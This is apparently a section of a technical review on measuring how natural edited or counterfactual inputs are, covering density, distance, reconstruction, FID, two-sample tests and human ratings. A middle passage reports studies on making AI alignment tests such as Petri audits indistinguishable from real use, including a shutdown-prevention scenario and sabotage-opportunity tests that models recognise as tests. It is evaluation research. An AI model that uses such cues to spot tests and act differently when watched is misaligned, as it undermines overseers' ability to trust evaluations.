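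Near-duplicates cause the opposite error. If a has a near-duplicate 0.01 away, an edited input 0.1 from a gets a ratio of 10, even if most real examples are one unit apart.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, treat an edited input as an outlier if its one-neighbour ratio exceeds 1. Many real inputs would fail this test. The ratio exceeds 1 whenever the input's nearest neighbour is closer to another example than to the input, which happens a third of the time for new points drawn uniformly at random along a line. A percentile of the ratios of held-out real inputs would be a safer threshold.

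Slack and colleagues used the ratio to check edits from models they had rigged. The models seemed to treat two groups equally, since the edits needed for a favourable decision were about as large for both. But when a small fixed shift was added to one group's inputs, the search found edits up to 20 times smaller. These edits looked more realistic by the ratio than the original ones, so it would not have alerted an auditor to the manipulation.

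*Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows* (Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that searches for edits whose density within the new class is at least the median for the training data. That threshold may be reasonable for a search, but a test of naturalness that used it would reject about half of the training examples. The paper also describes an earlier method, DACE, which minimises the local outlier factor (LOF) as part of its objective, so a good LOF is weak evidence that DACE's edits are natural.

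An edited input can also be close to real data and still get a prediction that the model did not learn from any nearby example. Laugel and colleagues therefore propose a second check, connectedness. An edited input passes if a chain of small steps links it to a real example of the new class without the prediction changing along the way. They tested this with a classifier they had set up to create small regions without training data, and 17.8% of the edited inputs failed. This check relates more directly to the model's behaviour than distance does, but the result depends on the permitted step size.

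### Isolation forests

An isolation forest scores how unusual an input is without using a distance measure. Each tree takes a random sample of the reference data and repeatedly splits it at a random value of a random feature until every example is alone. Unusual inputs are usually isolated after few splits. If h is the average number of splits needed to isolate an input x, and c is the average expected for a sample of that size, the score is 2^(−h/c). For samples of 256 examples, c is about 10.2, so an input isolated after an average of four splits scores 0.76, and one that takes 10.2 scores 0.5.

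Because each split uses only one feature, the method can miss rare combinations. Suppose the data form two clusters, around (0, 10) and (10, 0). An input at (0, 0) shares its first coordinate with one cluster and its second with the other, so isolating it often takes more splits than its distance from the data would suggest.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into a short code and then tries to rebuild the input from it. The reconstruction error is the squared distance between the input and the result:

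error(x′) = ‖x′ − AE(x′)‖²

An autoencoder trained on the reference data should reconstruct similar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly. *Semi-supervised counterfactual explanations* (2023) credits Dhurandhar and colleagues (2018) with adding the reconstruction error to the search for counterfactuals to penalise edits that leave the data distribution.

A low reconstruction error shows only that the autoencoder can reproduce the input. Suppose the reference data lie along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (5, 5), and the autoencoder stores each input as one number, its position along the diagonal. It reconstructs (3, 1) as (2, 2), with an error of 2, but it reconstructs (100, 100) perfectly even though that point is far from all the data.

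A low error can also mean that the edit has not achieved its purpose. If a program alters a handwritten 5 until a classifier reads it as a 3, but the picture still looks like a 5, an autoencoder trained on all digits will rebuild it well. Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, address this with two ratios that use separate autoencoders for the original class, the new class and all classes together:

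IM1 = ‖x′ − AE_new(x′)‖² / ‖x′ − AE_original(x′)‖²

IM2 = ‖AE_new(x′) − AE_all(x′)‖² / ‖x′‖₁

In IM2, ‖x′‖₁ is the sum of the absolute pixel values. Lower values of both ratios are meant to be better. IM1 is below 1 when the new class's autoencoder reconstructs the image more accurately than the original class's. IM2 is low when the new class's autoencoder and the general one produce similar images.

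In one example of a 5 edited into a 3, an unconvincing edit had an IM1 of 1.81 and an IM2 of 0.15, while a better edit had an IM1 of 1.04 and an IM2 of 0.12. The autoencoder trained on 5s reconstructed even the better edit slightly more accurately than the one trained on 3s did.

IM1 compares the reconstruction errors for two classes, so it can miss damage that neither autoencoder can rebuild. Suppose the errors are 6 for the new class and 4 for the original, which gives an IM1 of 1.5. If the editing tool also leaves noise that adds 100 to both errors, IM1 becomes 106 / 104 = 1.02, a better score for a noisier image. IM2's numerator compares the two reconstructions with each other, not with the edited image, so IM2 can remain low if both autoencoders smooth away a visible seam.

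### Fréchet Inception Distance

For edited images, researchers often report the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). They pass two sets of images through Inception, an ImageNet classifier, and compute the mean μ and covariance Σ of each set's embeddings. The distance is:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. FID is zero when the two sets have the same mean and covariance, and lower values are meant to indicate more realistic images. For one-dimensional embeddings, FID would be the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations.

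FID scores a set of images as a whole, so it can't show which edits are bad. Suppose one-dimensional embeddings of real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An edit that moves every embedding by 1 gives an FID of 1. If the edit ruins only a tenth of the images, moving their embeddings by 1 and leaving the rest unchanged, FID is 0.012.

FID also scores edited images too favourably when the comparison set contains their own originals, since the two versions share most of their pixels. Leaving every image untouched would give a perfect FID of 0. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, developed a method that repaints only a chosen region. FID improved when they used arbitrary regions, which they attribute largely to the method leaving much of each region unchanged.

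The usual fix is split FID (sFID), which avoids comparing edited images with their own originals. A tester randomly divides the originals into two halves, edits one half and measures the distance between the edited images and the untouched half. The tester repeats this with new splits and averages the distances. The table gives FID and sFID for the method of Sobieski and colleagues when it could repaint 20% or 30% of each image.

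| Change of label | FID, 20% | FID, 30% | sFID, 20% | sFID, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra and sorrel horse | 9.5 | 13.0 | 17.4 | 20.4 |
| Cheetah and cougar | 23.4 | 30.2 | 32.4 | 39.2 |
| Egyptian and Persian cat | 31.3 | 41.1 | 48.1 | 56.3 |

Using sFID instead of FID can change which method looks better. On the cat images, an earlier method called ACE had a lower (better) FID than LDCE-cls (93.6 against 102.7) but a higher sFID (156.7 against 140.7).

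sFID has no natural zero, because two finite sets of real photographs always differ somewhat, and both measures depend on the number of images. A tester can find the baseline by computing sFID with no edits at all. Splitting also leaves part of the original problem in place. An image that is 80% untouched photograph will resemble other photographs, even if the remaining 20% is poor. In the table, sFID rises with the repainted area, which could mean either that larger repaints are less realistic or simply that there is less real photograph left.

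FID can also overlook adversarial changes, which people may barely notice. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) therefore also report R-FID, which takes its embeddings from a network trained to resist such changes. They edited pictures of animals with five methods. REVISE and VSGD, two earlier methods, search the internal codes of an image generator. RSGD and RSGD-C also account for the geometry of those codes. PCG is their own method.

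| Method | FID | R-FID |
|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 18.5 | 50.1 |
| VSGD | 23.5 | 46.7 |
| RSGD | 12.9 | 37.8 |
| RSGD-C | 12.7 | 28.3 |
| PCG | 8.3 | 9.1 |

The two columns use different embeddings, so the rise from 18.5 to 50.1 can't be interpreted directly. Comparing the methods is more informative. RSGD and RSGD-C have nearly the same FID but very different R-FID, and REVISE drops from fourth on FID to last on R-FID. PCG ranks first on both, but it searches for edits using the embeddings of a similarly trained network, which probably improves its R-FID.

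Ntrougkas, Mezaris and Patras (2026), in *Counter-DECEIVR*, question whether a lower FID is better. They edit faces to change the decisions of deepfake detectors, and point out that no difference between the original and edited sets means the images weren't edited, while a very large difference means the edit destroyed them, so the best value lies somewhere in between. They make the same point about SSIM and LPIPS, which measure the structural and perceptual similarity of each image pair.

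On one combination of detector and dataset, for example, ACE had an FID of 12.6 but changed only 65% of the detector's decisions, while their own method had an FID of 22.9 and changed all of them. ACE would rank higher on FID alone, partly because it altered the images less.

Ntrougkas and colleagues therefore run each method at many editing strengths and plot FID against a measure of how efficiently the edits change the decision. This makes comparisons between methods fairer, but it doesn't establish which FID values count as natural. They chose an FID range of 10 to 30 because edits in that range were visible and preserved the person's identity. That choice relies on human judgement, as do many claims that an edit is plausible.

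### Comparing the scores with human ratings

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, tested whether such scores agree with people's ratings. They generated counterfactuals for three tabular datasets, on mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, using the method of Van Looveren and Klaise. They selected 85 of these counterfactuals, and 167 participants rated 12 each, so every counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings. Participants answered five questions, including whether the explanation was plausible and whether it was satisfying. Liedeker and colleagues also averaged the five answers into a combined quality score.

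They compared the ratings with seven automated metrics:

- **Sparsity:** the number of changed features.
- **Proximity:** the distance from the original.
- **Closeness:** the mean distance to the five nearest training examples.
- **Diversity:** how independent the changed features are of one another.
- **Oracle score:** the probability of the new class under the model, multiplied by its probability under a second model.
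- **Trust score:** the distance to the nearest other class divided by the distance to the predicted class.
- **Completeness:** the share of the model's most important features, weighted by importance, that the edit changed.

Closeness is the most direct naturalness score of the seven, but its correlation with the combined quality score was between −0.1 and 0.1 over all 85 counterfactuals. Only the trust score had a significant correlation, at 0.31.

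The results differed greatly between datasets. For mushrooms, closeness and several other metrics correlated negatively with satisfaction, sufficiency of detail and the combined score (−0.38 to −0.64). For obesity, most correlations were positive, and diversity, the trust score and completeness correlated with plausibility and other ratings at 0.37 to 0.52. For heart disease, no metric correlated significantly with any rating, so closeness did not predict plausibility there either.

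The direction of these correlations is uncertain. On the rating scale, 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no". Liedeker and colleagues interpret the negative correlations for mushrooms as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. That interpretation is correct only if they reversed the scale before the analysis, which they do not report. If they did not, participants preferred larger changes.

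Combining metrics helped little. In tests of all 127 possible combinations, linear models predicted satisfaction with the heart disease explanations worse than guessing the average rating. The best of the 127 random forests explained 33% of the variation, but the average was under 7%.

With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.5 or stronger. For heart disease, an observed correlation of zero would be compatible with a true value as high as 0.4. Pooling the datasets gives 85 counterfactuals and the same chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.3, but it can hide relationships that run in opposite directions in different datasets.

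The design may also have weakened the correlations. All the counterfactuals came from one method designed to keep them near real data, so the study probably included few very unnatural examples. Participants also seem to have answered all five questions similarly, since a single factor accounted for 74% of the variation in the ratings. And they judged whether an explanation was plausible, which differs from whether a mushroom with those features could exist. The study is good evidence against using closeness to real data as a substitute for user satisfaction, but weaker evidence about its value as a naturalness score.

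### Edits made by people

An earlier study, *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022), asked 42 students to edit 50 handwritten digits that a classifier had misread. The students knew the correct labels and could draw or erase to help the classifier recognise the digits. Half were told to make the smallest possible changes, but even they changed the images more than the methods designed to make minimal edits did.

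Delaney and colleagues then scored the human edits alongside those of four programs: Min-Edit, which uses the basic search described at the start of this section; CEM, which adds reconstruction error; VLK, the method of Van Looveren and Klaise; and REVISE. The confidence column gives the classifier's average probability for the new class over repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off. In this table, unlike the earlier one, a higher LOF score means a more ordinary image.

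| Source of the edits | Confidence | IM1 | LOF score, ten neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-Edit | 0.62 | 1.01 | 0.04 |
| CEM | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| VLK | 0.66 | 1.01 | 0.08 |
| REVISE | 0.33 | 1.04 | 0.32 |
| People | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.06 |

The human edits had the best IM1, but all five values were within 0.06 of one another. REVISE had by far the best LOF, although the classifier was least confident about its images. A tester could therefore reach opposite conclusions about REVISE depending on which score they used.

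Delaney and colleagues computed the human figures by averaging the participants' versions of each digit into one image and scoring that image. An average of many drawings is usually blurrier than any one of them, so these figures may not reflect what an individual would draw.

In a smaller test, five people edited sketches of objects. When the classifier mistook a helicopter for a mushroom, they added rotor blades, whereas the programs made barely visible changes to a few pixels. In both tests, human edits were also closer to prototypes, the most representative examples of a class. That makes them clear explanations but doesn't make them typical samples, because real collections contain many untidy digits and unfinished sketches, which a classifier also learns from.

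### Whether human judgement is the right standard

The case for human judgement is strongest when an edited input is meant to explain a decision to someone. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, describes human evaluation as the gold standard for this purpose. But it warns that an explanation can seem plausible to people without being faithful to the model, and that ratings of the same explanation vary with the task and the rater's cultural background.

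People can misjudge whether an edited input fits the training distribution. They may accept an adversarial image because they cannot see the pattern that changes the classifier's output. They may also reject images that are typical of the training data. For example, a person might object to the cut-out edges of the birds in Waterbirds, but such edges appear throughout the data used to train a classifier on that dataset.

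People compare an input with their own experience rather than with reference data the tester has chosen. This matters little for film reviews or photographs of cats, because most raters have seen many similar examples, but it matters more for blood test results or mushrooms described by 22 features. Raters could first study a sample of the training data, then try to pick out the edited input from a group of real ones. Their success rate would measure how detectable the edit was, which is closer to the tester's question than a satisfaction rating.

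Even if people cannot spot an edit, the model may not process the edited input normally. Human judgement is more dependable for checking the edit itself, such as whether the new label is correct and whether anything besides the intended cue has visibly changed. None of the scores in this section can establish that an edit meant to change only a bird's background left the bird unchanged.

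## Asking a classifier or language model to tell edited inputs from real ones

A tester can train a classifier to tell edited inputs from real ones and measure how well it does on new examples. Most of the scores described so far instead use a definition of unusual chosen in advance, such as a low density or a large distance from real data.

### The classifier two-sample test

A two-sample test is a statistical procedure for deciding whether two sets of examples came from the same distribution. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe a version that uses a classifier:

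1. Label real inputs 0 and edited inputs 1, with equal numbers of each.
2. Shuffle the inputs and split them, for example into halves.
3. Train a classifier on one half to predict the labels.
4. Measure its accuracy on the other half.
5. Work out how often guessing would do at least as well.

If edited and real inputs came from the same distribution, each answer on the held-out half would have a 50% chance of being correct. The number of correct answers on m held-out inputs would average m/2, with a standard deviation of √m / 2. For 200 held-out inputs, the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 7.1.

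Suppose the classifier gets 118 of 200 inputs right (59%). Guessing would do at least that well less than 1% of the time, so this is strong evidence that the groups differ. If it gets 108 right (54%), guessing would do at least as well about 14% of the time. To pass the usual 5% threshold, the classifier needs at least 113 correct answers.

A result below 113 doesn't show that the groups are the same, because the test may be too small. Lopez-Paz and Oquab approximate its power, the probability that it detects a real difference:

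power ≈ Φ((ε√m − z/2) / √(¼ − ε²))

Here ε is the classifier's true accuracy minus 0.5, z is 1.645 for a 5% threshold, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian.

| True accuracy | Held-out inputs | Chance of detecting the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 89% |
| 55% | 200 | 41% |
| 55% | 800 | 88% |

With enough data, the test also detects differences too small to matter. On 20,000 held-out inputs, an accuracy of 51% would easily be significant at the 5% level. The accuracy itself is therefore as important as the significance level.

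The data must be split between training and testing, which is a problem when there are few edits. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) points out that a tester wants as many examples as possible for both. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) considers split-sample tests unsuitable for small datasets and says that accuracy has low power because it can take only a limited number of values. Accuracy also counts a correct answer given with 51% confidence the same as one given with 99%.

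The AUROC of the classifier's predicted probabilities would use more of this information. To judge its significance, a tester can shuffle the held-out labels 1,000 times and recompute the AUROC each time. If 10 shuffles give an AUROC at least as high as the real one, the p-value is about 1%.

### Choosing the two groups

An original and its edited version should always be on the same side of the split between training and held-out data. Otherwise, a classifier that gives each held-out review the label of the most similar training review may copy the label from the review's other version, which has the opposite label. Its accuracy could then fall to zero even if the editing tool leaves an obvious trace.

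Keeping each pair on the same side prevents this, but the classifier's answers for the two versions are still related, and the coin-flip calculation assumes they are independent.

A classifier can also identify edited reviews by their sentiment. If the tool turns negative reviews into positive ones, all the edited reviews are positive, and the classifier can do well just by recognising praise. A better design would compare 200 edited reviews that were originally negative with 200 unrelated reviews that were positive to begin with. Half of each group then makes up the 200 held-out inputs in the example above.

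### What the classifier learns

The main advantage of this test is that the classifier learns which differences separate edited inputs from real ones. The simple word-based classifier described earlier recognised stress-test sentences that perplexity missed. The linear "oracle" trained on image embeddings also found differences that Mahalanobis distance did not use.

A tester can also inspect what the classifier learnt. Lopez-Paz and Oquab trained a classifier to separate photographs of happy, neutral and surprised faces from those of afraid, angry and disgusted ones. Its weights showed that the eyebrows, smile lines and lips distinguished the groups best. Sorting held-out inputs by predicted probability would show which edits the classifier recognises most easily.

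But the classifier may rely on an irrelevant difference. Lopez-Paz and Oquab applied the test to pictures of bedrooms and faces from generative adversarial networks of varying quality. Classifiers working directly on pixels recognised the generated pictures almost perfectly, however good they looked, because all the generators left faint checkerboard patterns.

They then gave the classifiers embeddings from a ResNet trained on ImageNet instead of pixels, and the test could rank the generators. This is riskier for edited inputs, because the tester will miss an artefact like the checkerboard if it changes the output of the model under test but not the ResNet's embeddings.

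It is safer to remove the suspected difference from both groups and repeat the test. Suppose a classifier recognises edited reviews with 90% accuracy, apparently because the editing tool writes curly apostrophes and most reviewers type straight ones. The tester straightens every apostrophe and trains a new classifier. If accuracy falls to 52%, the apostrophes were the main difference, but if it falls only to 85%, the tool leaves other traces.

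### Realism win rate

In 2026, researchers used a related method to check tests of AI agents. Many of these tests use Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic. One language model, the auditor, invents a situation and plays both the user and the computer system, while the model under test responds. This produces a transcript of the interaction.

Petri transcripts are built from scratch, not made by changing one feature of a real conversation, so findings about them do not apply directly to small edits. In both cases, though, a model that recognises a test may behave differently than in ordinary use.

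In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how recognisable such tests are. They gave a language model judge one test transcript and one transcript from real use, and asked it to rank them by realism. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge ranks the test transcript as more realistic. It should be about 50% if the judge cannot tell the two apart. If the judge ranked every pair by a single underlying score, the win rate would be 1 minus that score's AUROC.

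A language model judge needs no training, so a tester can use it with far fewer examples than a classifier needs. But it relies on its existing associations with tests and cannot learn how the edited inputs actually differ from the real ones.

Kissane and colleagues used five scenarios in which a coding agent must fix a bug without changing the software tests, one of which is impossible to pass. They ran each scenario ten times and compared the 50 transcripts with 25 of one researcher's real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

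Standard Petri's average win rate was 4.6%. It rose to 32.8% when the auditor could draw on real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. The judge still identified the test in about two-thirds of pairs, but it gave "too clean" as a reason much less often.

Some scenarios look like tests however well the auditor simulates them. In one, the tested model learns that it will be shut down and has a chance to prevent this. The win rate was near 0% even with the real materials. Rewriting the scenario raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the real materials to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%.

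Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) distinguishes cues in the task, such as access to sensitive information, from cues in the environment, such as inconsistent tool results. Removing task cues can change what the test measures. The distinction resembles the one between rare combinations and editing artefacts.

Kissane and colleagues also had the judge compare real transcripts with one another, including some from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. The judge tended to label the conversations with harmful requests as tests. A low win rate for a harmful scenario can therefore reflect this bias as well as flaws in the simulation.

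Better individual messages do not necessarily make a whole transcript more convincing. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes a tool that helped the auditor write more natural user messages. In a comparison of 50 test conversations with 25 from WildChat, the tool raised the win rate of the opening message from 23% to 47% but did not improve the win rate of the full transcripts.

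The judge's written reasoning suggests why. With the tool, it cited unrealistic user behaviour less often (7% of cases, down from 21%), but it still often cited harmful subject matter and stories that were too neat. When it mistook a real conversation for a test, it also cited harmful content but rarely a neat story, so a neat story seems to be the more specific sign of a test. An edited review could have a similar problem if every sentence reads naturally but the argument doesn't hold together.

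### Re-created coding tasks

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) set out to separate the effect of the environment from that of the task. They summarised tasks from real Claude Code sessions at the UK AI Security Institute, then ran those tasks in a simulated environment with a similar system prompt and tools. Three Claude models had to pick which of two transcripts, shown in random order, came from a test.

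Most models did worse than chance, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But all of them could still distinguish real sessions from scenarios that gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research. Souly and colleagues expect more capable models to recognise such tests more easily.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, September 2026) tests two ways to make Petri more realistic. In critique refinement, a copy of the tested model criticises the auditor's draft of each action and chooses the most realistic of several revisions. The other method runs the tested model inside real agent software, such as Claude Code, while the auditor still simulates the responses. The table gives win rates before and after each change, with the tested model as judge.

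| Tested model and judge | Critique refinement, about 149 scenarios | Real agent software, 24 coding scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% → 26% | 9% → 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% → 7% | 2% → 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% → 6% | 0.1% → 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% → 23% | 1% → 3% |

Combining the methods gave the highest win rate for every model on the coding scenarios, though GPT-5.5 still reached only 9%. The gains from real agent software alone were statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5.

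Ahlqvist and colleagues also re-created 50 real coding tasks and compared each transcript with the original session, showing every pair in both orders. Even the better of the two methods had a win rate below 20% with Sonnet 4.6 and with Opus 4.8. Souly and colleagues had found near-chance results on the same kind of comparison. The newer judges may be better at telling the transcripts apart, but the simulated environments and original sessions also differed between the two studies.

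Critique refinement can make transcripts follow the intended test less closely. With GPT-5.5, a score for how closely they did so fell from 0.88 to 0.73. An auditor can make a transcript more realistic by dropping the situation it was supposed to create, and an editing tool can likewise make a review more natural by leaving the cue alone. This does not explain the whole improvement, since win rates also rose in scenarios where the transcripts followed the instructions about as closely as before.

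Choosing inputs by their score also inflates the score. Ahlqvist and colleagues let the auditor try several versions of each test on Sonnet 4.6 and kept the version with the highest win rate. These versions averaged 25.8% on the comparisons used to choose them. The average was 17.6% when they used different real transcripts for choosing and for scoring. A tester who generates ten edits of a review and keeps the one a judge prefers should measure its naturalness against other real reviews, ideally with a different judge.

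### Continuing a real session

Of these methods, the one closest to ordinary editing starts from a real transcript. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut real coding sessions partway through and let an auditor continue them for up to three exchanges. They made 90 such transcripts from ten sessions and compared them with 30 other real sessions. The agent misbehaved in ten of those 30, so that misbehaviour alone would not identify a transcript as a test.

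The continued transcripts had a win rate of 42%, and the real sessions they continued had 43%. Transcripts that the auditor built from scratch had 29%. Comparing each test with its source is more informative than comparing it with 50%, because some real sessions look less realistic than others.

However, the judge saw the real beginning of each session as well as the continuation, so much of the similarity could come from text that the auditor did not write. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, may also be weak. It was fooled by 29% of the transcripts built from scratch, while the judges in the table above were fooled by at most 14% of standard Petri transcripts. The scenarios were different, though.

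### Order effects and small samples

The win rate can depend heavily on which transcript the judge sees first. In an experiment with ten Petri transcripts and ten WildChat conversations, Sonnet 4.5 ranked the Petri transcripts as more realistic 30 to 43 percentage points more often when they came second. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, the difference was 7 to 9 points.

The same judges also rated each transcript on its own, from 0 to 10. Every real conversation had a higher average rating than every test, which implies a win rate of 0%. But when they compared the transcripts in pairs, the win rate was 28% to 45% for Sonnet 4.5 and 4% to 7% for Opus 4.5, even after averaging over both orders.

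Averaging over both orders doesn't fully correct for a preference for the second transcript. Suppose a judge chooses the second transcript as the real one regardless of content in 40% of pairs and correctly identifies the test in the other 60%. The tests' win rate is 40% when they come second and 0% when they come first, for an average of 20% that is entirely due to the order preference. A judge that always chose the second transcript would produce a win rate of 50%, as if the tests were indistinguishable from real use.

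One remedy is to show every pair in both orders and report how often the verdict changes, which would be 40% of pairs in this example. Another is to report the win rate together with individual ratings and the tested model's remarks about being in a test.

Individual ratings are not clearly better. Kissane and colleagues found that the ratings clustered around a few values and that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently rated real sessions as tests. But a model being tested sees only its own conversation and has nothing to compare it with, so an individual rating is closer to its situation.

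The samples are also smaller than the number of comparisons. Comparing 50 tests with 25 real sessions gives 1,250 pairs, but each session appears in 50 of them. If the sessions all come from one researcher, the judge may be recognising that person's habits. Lim and Neo allowed for this repetition by treating their ten source sessions, not the 90 transcripts, as the sample. They found a difference from the source sessions of −1.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4.0 to 1.5).

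### Weak judges and harmless differences

A judge's failure to recognise edited inputs is less informative when the judge is less capable. In one set of standard Petri tests by Ahlqvist and colleagues, the win rate was 66% when Claude Haiku 4.5 was both the tested model and the judge, 12% when Sonnet 4.6 was both, and 3% when Opus 4.7 was both. The tested model changed along with the judge in these tests, but Kissane and colleagues found in a small experiment that changing the judge had a large effect and changing only the tested model had little.

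A judge's success can be just as misleading if it relies on a harmless difference. When Kissane and colleagues used a judge to find one test among many WildChat conversations, its response mentioned that the test was much longer than the others. Most WildChat conversations are short, so length distinguished the test from that collection but not from real use in general. Lim and Neo checked for this by cutting their transcripts and the source sessions to the same length, and the win rates remained almost equal, at 44% and 45%.

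A tester can check for both problems by running the same judge on several control groups. The table gives invented win rates for two judges. Each judge compares four groups of reviews with a separate set of real reviews.

| Reviews compared with real ones | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Other real reviews | 49% | 50% |
| Deliberately clumsy edits | 8% | 47% |
| Neutral rewrites by the editing tool | 34% | 49% |
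| Edits that change the cue | 32% | 48% |

Judge B's 48% in the last row is weak evidence about the edits, because this judge can hardly recognise even the clumsy ones. Judge A easily recognises the clumsy edits and also detects the edits that change the cue. But it detects the neutral rewrites almost as often, so it is probably responding to the tool's style rather than the new cue. If the tester changes the tool's settings and Judge A's last two figures both rise towards 49%, the edits have become harder to recognise, at least for that judge.

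## Whether a bad score means a misleading test result

A judge may recognise that an input has been edited, or the input may get a bad naturalness score, even though the model under test handles it normally. This is most likely to matter when a tester wants to separate two cues that usually occur together, because inputs that separate them must be unusual.

### Inputs that are rare by design

The argument against rejecting low scores has three premises:

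1. If two cues always point to the same answer, the model's output can't show which of them it used. The tester therefore needs inputs in which the cues conflict.
2. If the cues usually agree in training, inputs in which they conflict are rare there.
3. An accurate density model gives rare inputs a lower density than common ones, other things being equal.

A tester who rejects low-density inputs will therefore tend to reject the ones that make the test work. Removing one cue instead of reversing it has the same problem, because an input with only one of the two cues is also rare.

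In the Waterbirds training set, for example, 95% of the images show a bird on its usual kind of background, according to *ExMap* (2024). The dataset's creators deliberately departed from this distribution in the validation and test sets, which contain a much larger share of birds on unusual backgrounds, because they wanted enough of these images to measure accuracy reliably.

Suppose each cue has two equally common values and the cues agree in 95% of training inputs. Each matching combination then has a probability of 0.475, and each conflicting one has a probability of 0.025. The penalty for reversing one of two matching cues is log₂(0.475 / 0.025) = 4.25 bits if the rest of the input stays equally likely. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of agreement.

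| Agreement in training | Cost of a conflict (bits) | Bits per dimension, 32×32 colour image | Conflicts expected in 50,000 training inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.58 | 0.0005 | 12,500 |
| 95% | 4.25 | 0.0014 | 2,500 |
| 99.9% | 9.96 | 0.0032 | 50 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | 0 |

For images, these penalties are tiny. A blur so slight that it improved the score by only 0.01 bits per dimension would improve the total by 31 bits, about seven times the penalty for a conflict at 95% agreement. The third premise is true when other things are equal, but they rarely are, so a likelihood threshold on pixels would accept or reject conflicting images almost entirely for other reasons.

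The penalty has a larger effect when the score has few dimensions. For example, a penalty of 4.25 bits raises the perplexity of a five-token sentence by 80%. Scores based on a classifier's own responses can also depend mainly on the cues. One such score, described earlier, flagged most of the conflicting images in the Waterbirds training set.

If two cues always agree in training, any input on which they conflict lies outside the support of the training distribution. A classifier that uses only the first cue would then give the same answers on all the training data as one that uses only the second, so only an input from outside the support could distinguish them. Hase and colleagues object to such inputs because the training data may not determine the model's output on them. But the training data also doesn't determine which of two perfectly matched cues the network learns, and the tester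 needs such inputs to find out. The main danger is that the network's answer to a conflicting input reflects neither cue.

### When extrapolation misleads

This danger is real for some models. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) studied a common test of feature importance, which shuffles one feature's values across a dataset and measures how much the model's error rises. If a dataset records both gender and pregnancy, shuffling one of them creates records of pregnant men. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) gives the example of retired children.

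Hooker and Mentch simulated outcomes from a formula with ten features, so they knew how much each one mattered. When the features were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear models all ranked them correctly. They then gave two features a correlation of 0.9. The forests and networks ranked this pair above three other features with the same true weight, and often above a feature with a weight 20% larger. The linear models still ranked all the features correctly.

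The shuffled data filled regions where the training set had almost no examples. There, a random forest averages outcomes from distant training points, so its predictions can change a lot even if the shuffled feature has no real effect. A linear model extends the same straight-line relationship everywhere. The unnatural inputs therefore produced misleading test results only for the flexible models.

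One remedy is to shuffle a feature only among inputs that are otherwise similar. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* proposes a version that provably preserves the original distribution, under an assumption about how the features are correlated. It reports that this version identifies the important features much better. However, the review *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) warns that such restrictions change what the measure means.

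A classifier might identify the type of bird in an image only by the background, which matches the bird 95% of the time. If a tester shuffles the backgrounds across all the images, they match the birds half the time, and accuracy falls from 95% to 50%. If the tester shuffles them only among birds of the same type, 95% of the images still have a matching background, so accuracy stays at 95%. The second test stays entirely within the training distribution, but it assigns zero importance to the only cue the classifier uses.

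### Scoring the parts separately

One reply to the rare-by-design argument is that a tester can score the parts of an input separately from their combination. Each part should be ordinary, while the combination can be as rare as the test requires. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019) does something similar for whole datasets of questions built from known rules. It calls the parts atoms and their combinations compounds, and measures how far each distribution differs between training and test data:

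divergence = 1 − Σ pᵅ q¹⁻ᵅ

Here p and q are the shares of an atom or compound in the training and test data. The exponent α is 0.5 for atoms, which requires the two distributions to match closely. For compounds it is 0.1, so whether a compound occurs in training at all matters more than how often it occurs.

Suppose the cues agree in 95% of training examples and conflict in every test example, with the two kinds of conflict equally common in the test. Each value of each cue is equally common in both datasets, so the atom divergence is 0. The compound divergence is 1 − 2 × 0.025^0.1 × 0.5^0.9 = 0.26. If the conflicts never occurred in training, the compound divergence would be 1. A tester could require a low atom divergence and accept a high compound divergence, as the benchmark does.

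This works only if the tester can list the parts in advance and change one without altering the others. A question generated by rules has such a list, but a photograph does not. Pasting a bird onto a land background also changes the light, the shadows and the edge of the cut-out. Checking only the bird and the background would miss a seam between them.

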